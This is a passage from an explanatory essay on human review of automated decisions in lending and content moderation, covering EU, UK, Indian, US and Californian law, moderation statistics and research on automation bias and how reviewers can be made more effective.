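On this view, adding race and sex to the model would not solve the problem. The disadvantages a Black woman faces can differ from the sum of those faced by Black men and white women, and someone still has to judge which differences matter.

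Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call it "doxastic negligence" (from the Greek for belief) when an official concludes how to treat someone from a system's output alone. They think she should also ask what options exist besides approval and refusal, how badly a refusal would affect the applicant, and whether her own biases are influencing her. Sometimes she should suspend judgement until she knows more. They also think a lender should offer a more lenient rate to an applicant whom injustice has put at a disadvantage.

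The third premise is the hardest to defend. The single mother may well have a claim against the society that failed to provide childcare, but it is less clear that a mortgage lender should meet it. If the prediction is right, approving the loan could leave her with a debt she cannot pay. A lower rate would help more, but someone would have to fund it. One could also agree that she deserves better terms but see this as a matter of fair outcomes rather than fair procedure. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that a sceptic could take this position and still agree with their practical conclusions.

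Weighing each applicant's history also makes decisions less consistent. Officials need discretion to do it, and some will use that discretion to favour people like themselves. An applicant who gets a worse rate than someone with the same score may reasonably want to know why.

A lender could reduce this conflict by asking every applicant, before it decides, whether something outside their control had interrupted their income or damaged their credit record. It could also publish how each kind of answer affects the terms. The single mother could then explain her employment gaps, and the gardener could explain her winter income. A person would still have to judge some answers, because nobody can list every relevant misfortune in advance.

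## Content regulation: reasons and appeals for millions of decisions

A large platform makes too many decisions to ask each user about their circumstances beforehand, as a mortgage lender can, so it usually acts first and lets the user object afterwards.

### How a platform handles a post

When a user uploads the phone video of a street beating from the earlier example, with its caption asking for witnesses, software first compares it with files the platform has already banned. To do this quickly, it computes a hash, a short code derived from the file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash barely changes when someone resizes or compresses a picture. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta released in 2019, gives each image a 256-bit code, and a platform might treat two images as the same if their codes differ by at most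 31 bits. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images.

Matching software identifies footage but not the reason for posting it. If attackers posted a video of their attack to boast and the platform banned it, the software would also remove the same video when someone posted it to appeal for witnesses.

New material goes to classifiers, which estimate the probability that a post breaks a rule. A platform might automatically remove posts above 97 per cent, send those between 60 and 97 per cent to moderators, and leave the rest up. It can also give a language model the written rule and the post, and use it to judge whether the post breaks the rule. The platform can then change the rule by editing a prompt instead of training a new classifier on thousands of examples. But a language model costs more per post, so it makes most sense for posts that a cheaper classifier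 scores as borderline.

If the platform ranks the queue by probability, severity and expected audience, it puts a possible death threat that 100,000 people are about to see ahead of a near-certain insult that 40 people will see.

Finally, the platform chooses a sanction. It can remove a post, put it behind a warning screen, restrict it to adults, show it to fewer people, stop it from earning money or block it in one country. Users who repeatedly break the rules can lose their accounts. A warning screen would probably be enough for the street video, since witnesses could still find it.

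### What European users are owed

In the statement of reasons required by Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, cite the law or contract term it applied, disclose whether software found the post or made the decision, and explain how to appeal.

Article 20 gives users, and people who reported a post that the platform left up, at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. But the first moderation decision can be fully automated, so a user who never complains may never get a human review.

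Article 21 lets users take a dispute, free or for a nominal fee, to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Platforms must cooperate in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind them. Users can still go to court.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms in the 180 days before September 2026, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had fully automated 43 per cent of the decisions behind these statements.

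That percentage is a poor guide to social media, because a few marketplaces account for most of the volume. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a site that regroups the official data. Nor did people necessarily review the other 57 per cent, about 12 million decisions a day, with care. Spending five minutes on each would take about 167,000 reviewers working six hours a day. People probably gave many of them only a glance, or one person dealt with thousands of similar listings at once.

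The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms took 99 per cent of these decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions. A user can therefore win an appeal by showing that the platform misapplied its rule, but will find it harder to challenge the rule itself.

### How often platforms lose

The independent bodies overturned 52 per cent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, compared with the 30 per cent that platforms reverse on internal appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives more recent figures, for April 2025 to March 2026. The table shows the disputes in which the Centre's staff could review the content.

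| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All | About 2,900 | 59% |

In another 7,378 disputes the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. With these defaults included, users won 88 per cent of the time, but a default shows only that the platform failed to cooperate.

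Users who win an appeal to an outside dispute body often find that the platform doesn't carry out the decision. Three campaign groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions from Appeals Centre Europe about posts that platforms had left up, and the Centre knows of only a handful that were carried out. At User Rights, another dispute body, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90 per cent of TikTok cases but only about 13 per cent of cases involving Meta's platforms, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

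### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Because users choose what to appeal, a reversal rate depends partly on how many of them appeal wrongful removals. The table shows two invented platforms that each remove a million posts. For simplicity, their appeal reviewers never make mistakes.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 (2%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 2,000 | 1,000 |
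| Appeals against correct removals | 4,900 | 4,500 |
| Reversal rate | 29% | 18% |
| Wrongful removals never corrected | 18,000 | 99,000 |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes as platform A but has the lower reversal rate, because only 1 per cent of its wronged users appeal, compared with 10 per cent at platform A. Platform B might have hidden the appeal button or written vague reasons. A regulator that rewarded low reversal rates would encourage platforms to do both.

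A platform could estimate its true error rate by having independent reviewers check a random sample of its decisions. If 2 per cent are wrong, a sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate within about one percentage point. But a language used in 1 per cent of posts would account for only about ten of the 1,000, so the platform would need a separate sample for each less common language. It would also have to sample posts it left up, because a sample of removals would not include the violations it missed.

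### Deadlines that favour removal

Some laws limit how long a platform can take.

| Rule | Who asks for removal | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, terrorist content | A national authority | 1 hour |
| India, nudity or impersonation | A user who complains | 2 hours (previously 24) |
| India, unlawful content | The government or a court | 3 hours (previously 36) |
| US, intimate images shared without consent | The person shown, or someone acting for them | 48 hours |

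The shortest deadline directly affects very few posts. European authorities had issued only around 350 orders under the terrorism rule by the end of 2023, according to *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online* (Pingen, 2024). The authority issuing an order has already judged the post, so the platform mainly needs someone on duty to remove it. But the authority can be wrong or biased. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) finds that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

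The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to judge private removal requests themselves. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the 48-hour limit for removal, which also covers known identical copies, in May 2026. A violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). But according to the law firm ZwillGen, a platform that follows the process is protected from claims over removing an image that appears unlawful, even if it turns out to be lawful.

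Like the gardener's bank, a platform can set its cut-off by comparing the costs of the two mistakes. If it loses F by leaving up an unlawful image and B by removing a lawful one, it saves money on average by removing any image whose probability of being unlawful is above

B / (B + F)

If a wrongful removal costs the platform $10 in lost custom and F is the full penalty, the platform should remove an image even when the chance that it is unlawful is only 1 in 5,000. If the FTC penalises one violation in 1,000, F falls to about $53 and that chance must reach 16 per cent before removal is worthwhile. The incentive to remove therefore depends heavily on enforcement. The lawyer Jess Miers calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*. The formula shows why she might be right, but enforcement is too recent to settle the question.

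India has gone furthest: in addition to the shorter deadlines, since February 2026 it has required large platforms to use automated tools to find and block content "exactly identical" to material they removed after an official notice. Vengattil and Kalra report in *What is Modi's automated takedown law* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to the number of legal requests.

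The youth wing of the opposition Congress party is suing Meta and the government. It argues that the software also blocked birthday greetings and a wedding invitation whose only common feature was the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. The software may be matching a photograph from a banned post and ignoring everything around it, though this would not explain posts that contain only his name. Meta opposed the claim on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January (Sinha, 2026, *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*). The legal news site LiveLaw has brought a separate case. Meta blocked two of its reels about Supreme Court proceedings within 15 minutes of upload, according to NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta*.

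The Indian rule requires "appropriate human oversight" of the tools. But according to the Congress lawsuit, Meta's notices mentioned only an automated system and "legal requirements", without citing any order. Users can hardly contest an order they have not seen. An Indian High Court has held that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). In a December advisory, the government asked platforms to share takedown notices with the users concerned (Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026)). When software blocks a post as a copy, this will help the user only if the platform can trace the match back to the original notice.

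### The harm done while a post stays up

The Indian government defends the short deadlines on the grounds that harmful content spreads rapidly, according to Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours*. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer et al., 2023) supports this, estimating that the median tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes. If the remaining views halved every 80 minutes, about 60 per cent of a tweet's views would still be to come after one hour, 21 per cent after three hours and practically none after 36 hours.

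This calculation understates the value of slower removals, because people copy and share harmful posts. Philipp Schneider and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu modelled this spread in *The Effectiveness of Moderating Harmful Online Content* (2023) and found that removal within 24 hours could still reduce harm, even on a platform as fast as Twitter, with the greatest benefit for the most harmful content.

The case for a short deadline is strongest for intimate images. Each new viewer adds to the harm, and a caption rarely makes publication acceptable. Mistakes are still possible, because nobody can tell from an image whether the person in it consented to publication. A false report could cost an adult performer income.

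Political posts also lose their audience within hours, but their meaning depends on context. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute. By then a report on a court hearing or an election rally has lost most of its value, even if the platform restores it. A government that requires removal within three hours should therefore also set a short deadline for restoring posts that a platform removed by mistake.

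### Language models compared with moderators

Short deadlines make platforms rely more on software, so its accuracy matters. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Adi Levi and colleagues at the advertising technology company Zefr tested how well several models and human moderators could identify videos that advertisers might want to avoid, such as those about drugs or war. On a set of 1,500 videos, the humans had an F1 score of 0.98 and the best model 0.91. The F1 score combines the share of flagged videos that were actually unsuitable with the share of unsuitable videos that were flagged. The humans cost nearly 40 times as much as the cheapest model. People supplied the correct answers, which probably favoured the human moderators. Companies have since replaced those models, so the gap may now be smaller.

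A single model may apply a rule more uniformly than thousands of moderators do, but different models apply different standards. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups (*Model-Dependent Moderation*, 2025). The systems often differed on whether the same sentence was hate speech, and they differed more for some groups than others. Some treated a slur as harmful in any sentence, while others took context into account. A platform that switches models can therefore change what its users may say even if its published rules stay the same.

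Both people and software can misjudge posts written in dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the people who had labelled the training examples. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Moderators could easily be given the same information.

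Language models have not solved this problem. Fahim Faisal and colleagues tested three of them on toxic text in 60 language varieties (*Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, 2024). The models' ratings of the same content varied between dialects and differed even more from human ratings.

Moderation can also fail speakers of small languages by removing too little. The Slovak group digiQ appealed to Appeals Centre Europe about posts that platforms had left up, most of which contained hate speech in Slovak. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 84 per cent of the cases it could review. This shows that platforms leave up many clear violations, but it does not measure how much hate speech they miss in Slovak, because digiQ chose which posts to submit.

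### Whether to judge the system or the single decision

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that regulators pay too much attention to individual posts and appeals. The decisions that matter most come earlier, when a company sets thresholds, chooses which languages to staff and decides how many mistakes to accept. An appeal corrects the decision about one post for a user who complained, but it does not change those earlier choices. Douek proposes that platforms publish their moderation plans, undergo audits of how well they follow them, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or relations with governments.

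A case at the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, supports her. Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and its software removed every copy it found. The board reported in 2022 that 215 users had appealed and 98 per cent of them had won. Meta nevertheless left the cartoon in the bank until the board took up the case, so the software kept removing it from other people's accounts.

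Others think platforms owe each user due process. The Santa Clara Principles, which digital rights groups and academics first published in 2018, call for notice to every affected user and an appeal to a person not involved in the first decision. Rory Van Loo argues in *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (2021) that the law should make platforms follow fair procedures, as it already does for some disputes between businesses and their customers. On this view, a low average error rate does not resolve the complaint of someone whose account the platform closed by mistake, just as a good credit model does not resolve the gardener's.

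Douek is right about most single posts. With 21 million decisions a day, careful individual review would take more people than platforms are ever likely to hire, and correcting one bad entry in a matching bank can help more users than hundreds of appeals. But individual procedures also supply evidence about the system. The Congress party's lawsuit relies on notices that Meta sent to individual users, and without them nobody outside Meta could have pieced together the pattern. Audits alone would leave a company or its auditor to decide which mistakes to look for. The DSA sensibly requires individual procedures and also makes the largest platforms assess the risks of their systems and pay for independent audits.

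The more serious the sanction, the more individual attention the user should get. Removing a holiday photograph does little harm, so a random audit that improves the software may be enough. But a user who loses an account can lose an income, years of messages and contact with friends, so a person should review the case properly. European users have had the least success in getting such reviews. By March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, but platforms had supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150.

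## Human oversight: what the law asks for and which designs work

A law that gives people a right to human review has to define what counts as review. If a glance at a screen is enough, a platform or a bank can comply without anyone considering the case.

### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

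In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score is itself a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A company that produces such a score therefore cannot rely on the word "solely" and say that somebody else decides. After a lender refused a woman a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA told her her score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, neither company could be made to explain the score, because the agency would have decided nothing and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated it.

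This test depends on what lenders do with a score, not on whether an employee signs the refusal. The applicant can therefore demand an explanation without having to show that bank staff failed to use their own judgment.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

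Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on providers, although deployers control many of the causes. An employer that gives recruiters four minutes for five résumés may do more to cause over-reliance than the company that designed the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to show that a reviewer relied too much on the system, and for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer.

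Britain has relaxed its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old rules banned such decisions with narrow exceptions, while the new ones, in effect since 5 February 2026, allow them subject to safeguards. An organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the old right against such decisions would survive only for those using "special category" data, such as health or ethnic origin. The change may be less significant for loans, because the EU rule also has an exception for contracts.

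The British Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful. Under parallel rules for the police, headed *Automated individual decisionmaking* in the Data Protection Act 2018, anyone judging whether a person has meaningfully reconsidered a decision must consider how far the new conclusion came from profiling. *Data protection and privacy*, the relevant part of the 2025 Act, also lets ministers declare that certain kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, advises that review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". It adds that other laws often require human review even where a decision is not solely automated.

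California has the most specific test. Its rules apply when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology* quotes the three requirements for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed all references to AI from the rules, which cover any computation on personal information that replaces human decision-making. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the National Law Review.

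A business that meets all three requirements doesn't have to offer people an opt-out or access to details of how the technology reached a decision. This gives it a reason to train reviewers and let them disagree. But a reviewer could meet the requirements and still miss most of the system's mistakes, because the test doesn't measure results.

### What a reviewer needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight depends on four conditions. The gardener's loan officer shows what each involves:

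- **Causal power.** He can change the result. The Polish job advisers whose managers forbade overrides lacked this power, whatever the official procedure allowed. The EDPS adds that an official may not dare to use it, for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right.
- **Access to relevant knowledge.** He can see the gardener's bank statements and knows that the model ignores rent.
- **Self-control.** He can act on his own judgement, which is harder if he is exhausted or distracted at the end of a shift.
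- **Fitting intentions.** He wants to find mistakes, and is not mainly trying to meet a quota or help his brother.

California's test covers roughly the first two. A reviewer with training and authority could satisfy it even if her manager pays her per file closed, which would undermine her intentions.

### Noticing mistakes and deciding to act on them

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions will miss some errors and reverse some correct outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer and colleagues, 2024) describes this with signal detection theory. The theory separates two things that an override rate combines: the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and her threshold, which is how suspicious she must be before she acts.

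Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer has some level of suspicion about each output. Her suspicion averages 0 for correct outputs and a higher number, d′, for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. She reverses every output for which her suspicion exceeds a threshold.

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold | Wrong outputs reversed | Correct outputs reversed | Mistakes at the end |
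|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Low threshold | 1.5 | 0.75 | 77 | 204 | 227 |
| Higher threshold | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Better information | 2.5 | 1.5 | 84 | 60 | 76 |

The reviewer with the low threshold catches more errors than her more cautious colleague, but she more than doubles the number of mistakes. Only the better-informed reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the software. But if missing an error does nine times as much harm as reversing a correct output, the total harm is 411 with the low threshold, 510 with the higher one and 900 without review. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, while more sensitivity is always an improvement.

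An office can estimate sensitivity from cases where it knows the right answer:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs reversed) − z(share of correct outputs reversed)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations. For the first reviewer, z(0.77) is about 0.75 and z(0.23) about −0.75, so d′ is 1.5. The method is much less useful for judging whether a prison sentence is deserved, because there is no agreed list of wrong outputs to count.

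### When a human in the loop lowers accuracy

A reviewer who has no information beyond what the software uses is likely to have low sensitivity. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a test of such a case in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. They had 292 students at ETH Zurich use short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person, and they knew that both were equally accurate on average.

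When students had to accept the estimate as it was, they chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Being able to adjust the estimate raised that figure by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than those with small errors, even though the large errors most needed correcting.

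The loss of accuracy was not statistically significant for estimates from the algorithm alone. The students also had no expertise and no second source of information, such as a caller's story or a bank statement. The experiment shows that permission to change an answer is not enough, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who have expertise or other information.

Expertise does not guarantee effective oversight, however. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article from the French data protection regulator's research lab, describes a study of clinicians choosing treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Those with a system's advice did about as well as those without it, and both groups did worse than the system alone. Wrong advice made the clinicians' choices worse. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell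 significantly when the suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were.

### Making the reviewer think first

One way to get an independent judgement is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Barot thinks this arrangement is among the best suited to real oversight. She cites an experiment in which the quality of advice affected doctors' diagnoses whether they thought the advice came from AI or a colleague. Perhaps the doctors followed the advice because they had not yet formed a view, rather than because they deferred to machines.

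Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so deciding first did not clearly make them better at spotting bad advice. Recording a reading first took no longer, but it made them less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The main drawback is that people reject good advice because they have already committed themselves.

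Forced reflection puts a small obstacle between the reviewer and the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with people who were asked to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Participants had to make their own choice first, wait while the AI appeared to work, or click to see its suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an office that chose its software based on staff preferences would probably reject the better design.

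An obstacle on every case wastes time on easy ones, so some designers add it only when the model is uncertain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two versions. Selective abstention withholds an uncertain prediction, so the official decides unaided. Selective friction shows the prediction with a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

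Here p is the predicted probability, and H ranges from 0, when p is 0 or 100 per cent, to 1, when p is 50 per cent. A bank that flags every case with an H of at least 0.9 would flag predictions between about 32 and 68 per cent.

The gardener's predicted risk of 11 per cent gives an H of only 0.5, so the officer would see no flag. H is low because the model predicts that she will probably repay. But the bank refused her because her risk is one point above its cut-off of 10 per cent, and a tiny error in the model would have changed that result. A bank with a low cut-off should flag predictions near the cut-off instead of those near 50 per cent.

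Either version can also disadvantage people about whom the model has little data. With abstention, more of them face slow manual review and depend on the habits of whichever officer gets the file. Sargeant and colleagues argue that friction is easier to defend under British discrimination law, because the decision-maker still sees the prediction in every case. They do not claim that friction produces better decisions, and they note that people often misunderstand displays of uncertainty.

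In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues had people judge wildlife photographs that an AI had passed on as uncertain. People did best when they knew the AI had passed the picture on but did not see its guess, which supports abstention. However, a photograph contains everything a person needs to judge it, whereas a loan officer can predict the future no better than the model can. The more accurate design for photographs may therefore be the worse one for loans, and a bank would have to weigh any gain in accuracy against the risk of discrimination.

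### Warnings and planted errors

Telling reviewers that the system makes mistakes takes less work than redesigning it. Cordula Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested such a warning with people who used an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. Some received general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led to more checking, but the reminder of responsibility did not.

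People who checked more also selected more suitable applicants, but this does not prove that the warning improved their choices, because careful people may both check more and choose better. Warnings also have limits when the advice is only slightly biased. The Joint Research Centre warned participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but their choices still moved towards that model's bias.

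Kupfer and colleagues mention an earlier flight simulation in which accountability for performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. This may be because participants expected to answer for the result, rather than only being told they were responsible. In another flight study, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. This offers some support for the AI Act's awareness requirement, although a cockpit simulator is very different from a benefits office.

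People learn more about a system's mistakes by encountering them. In tests with industrial control tasks, participants whose training included real system errors relied on the system less afterwards. An office can continue this training on the job by mixing files with known errors into the regular caseload.

Research on visual search gives good reason to expect this to help. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. In a 2007 study, they found that rarity mainly changed people's threshold for reporting a target. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept that threshold at a useful level when targets became rare again. Reviewers of a good system face the same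 problem, because they may go for days without seeing an error.

Planted files also measure reviewers' performance. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is 80 per cent, give or take about 11 points. But planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, and staff may learn to recognise the fakes or resent them. A lower threshold also leads reviewers to reverse more correct outputs, so the office has to count those too. Above all, the office needs a reliable way to stop a planted refusal from reaching a real applicant.

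### A second reviewer

Two reviewers who each miss 40 per cent of errors will both miss only 16 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but still 40 per cent, at twice the cost, if the second simply trusts the first. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

The AI Act nevertheless relies on this protection for remote biometric identification, such as face matching. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police. Both can still mistake a close resemblance for a match, as can happen with Detroit's three sign-offs.

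Barot describes a more independent arrangement in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. A third party settles disagreements, ideally without knowing which answer came from whom. This prevents the person from copying the AI and the third party from deferring to it. It requires a full human decision in every case, so it saves no labour and suits decisions where a mistake would cause serious or irreversible harm. It also cannot catch an error that the person and the AI both make.

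### Checking the reviewers and limiting their work

Auditors of overrides check whether reviewers disagreed with the system in the right cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

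The hotline staff seem to have had information that the Zurich students lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could consult other records, so they could spot a mistaken score. The study is good evidence that reviewers with their own information can notice a system's mistakes, though it couldn't establish that every override was correct.

Most offices will not have a system fault to study, but they can take a random sample of decisions and have someone experienced decide each case again without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's answer. The sample should include cases where the first reviewer accepted the recommendation, because an audit of overrides alone would miss the errors the reviewer let through.

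American laboratories that screen cervical smears for cancer combine such checks with a workload limit. Under federal rules, a screener may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows about 4.8 minutes for each. A more experienced colleague must also recheck at least 10 per cent of the cases the screener called negative. The limit still matters when software marks suspicious areas of a slide. Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that accuracy fell significantly when screeners using such a system examined more than 100 slides a day, although only three screeners took part. This agrees with the evidence that patent examiners searched less when they had fewer hours.

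These protections take time from other cases. Suppose the office with 20 reviewers adds test files with planted errors, equal to 2 per cent of its real cases, and rechecks 10 per cent of its decisions. At five minutes a file, its capacity falls from 1,440 real cases a day to about 1,286. If it still receives 1,440, its backlog grows by about 154 a day. Without more staff or fewer cases, a workload limit therefore shifts the burden from people whose cases are reviewed poorly to people who wait.

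### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some insist that officials can override the system, and others require "meaningful" human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on the assumption that a person will correct their mistakes.
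2. Research shows that people mostly can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice, override good advice and introduce biases of their own.
3. The policies therefore allow the algorithms without providing the protection that was supposed to justify them.
4. They also make flawed systems look legitimate, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame onto front-line staff.
5. An agency should therefore have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before deployment.

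Green would also require public, democratic review of the agency's case. He calls this a move from human oversight to institutional oversight, because the people who choose the system would have to defend it rather than rely on a clerk to catch its faults.

The second step has exceptions. The Allegheny staff noticed wrong scores, and Angelova and colleagues found that a tenth of judges improved on an algorithm. But an agency cannot assume that its own staff will be among the exceptions, which supports Green's demand for evidence in each case. The fourth step seems right about Robodebt, where checking individual notices could not have made the averaging rule lawful.

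His remedy has drawbacks too. The Dane County trial took more than two years, and its final results came out four years later. An agency that waited that long would keep making unaided decisions in the meantime, and those could be worse. Nobody demands a trial before letting an official decide alone. But an agency can often run a smaller test. It could give staff 200 old files with known outcomes and known errors, set the deadlines they will face in practice, and find out within weeks how many of the errors they catch. If they catch only 30 per cent, the agency can no longer present review as a safeguard.

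### The case for keeping a person

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend human review but accept that overseers may rely too much on AI, lack time or know too little to challenge it. They think an extra safeguard is better than none because a person can correct errors and bias, answer for the decision, and show empathy.

The first reason depends on the kind of evidence Green demands. A weak safeguard is no better than nothing if it makes decisions worse, as the students' adjustments did, or leads an agency to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected.

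Accountability gives a stronger reason to name someone who must defend the decision, but that person need not review each case. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a clinician who confirms an AI's diagnosis and is then accountable for it. Holding her accountable is fair if she could examine the patient and disagree, but not if she had 43 seconds and no access to the patient, because she would then take the blame for a system she barely controls.

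To illustrate empathy, they describe a teacher who notices that a student keeps failing. She talks to him and learns that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings, so she extends his deadlines or changes the form of assessment. More accurate grade predictions would not have had the same effect, because the teacher learned something that wasn't in anyone's data and could do more than pass or fail him. This is a good argument for contact with the person concerned. It gives little support to review based only on a score and a file, because even a sympathetic reviewer may never learn about the siblings.

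Corrêa and colleagues also conclude that the AI Act only partly serves these aims. Among other gaps, it has no provisions on how an organisation should arrange oversight or how long a person should do it, so a deployer could appoint a trained overseer and have her monitor a screen all day.

### Oversight as a system of several people

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for human oversight that includes the organisation around the reviewer. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person finds faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects bad outputs and accepts good ones, and in the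 best case the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

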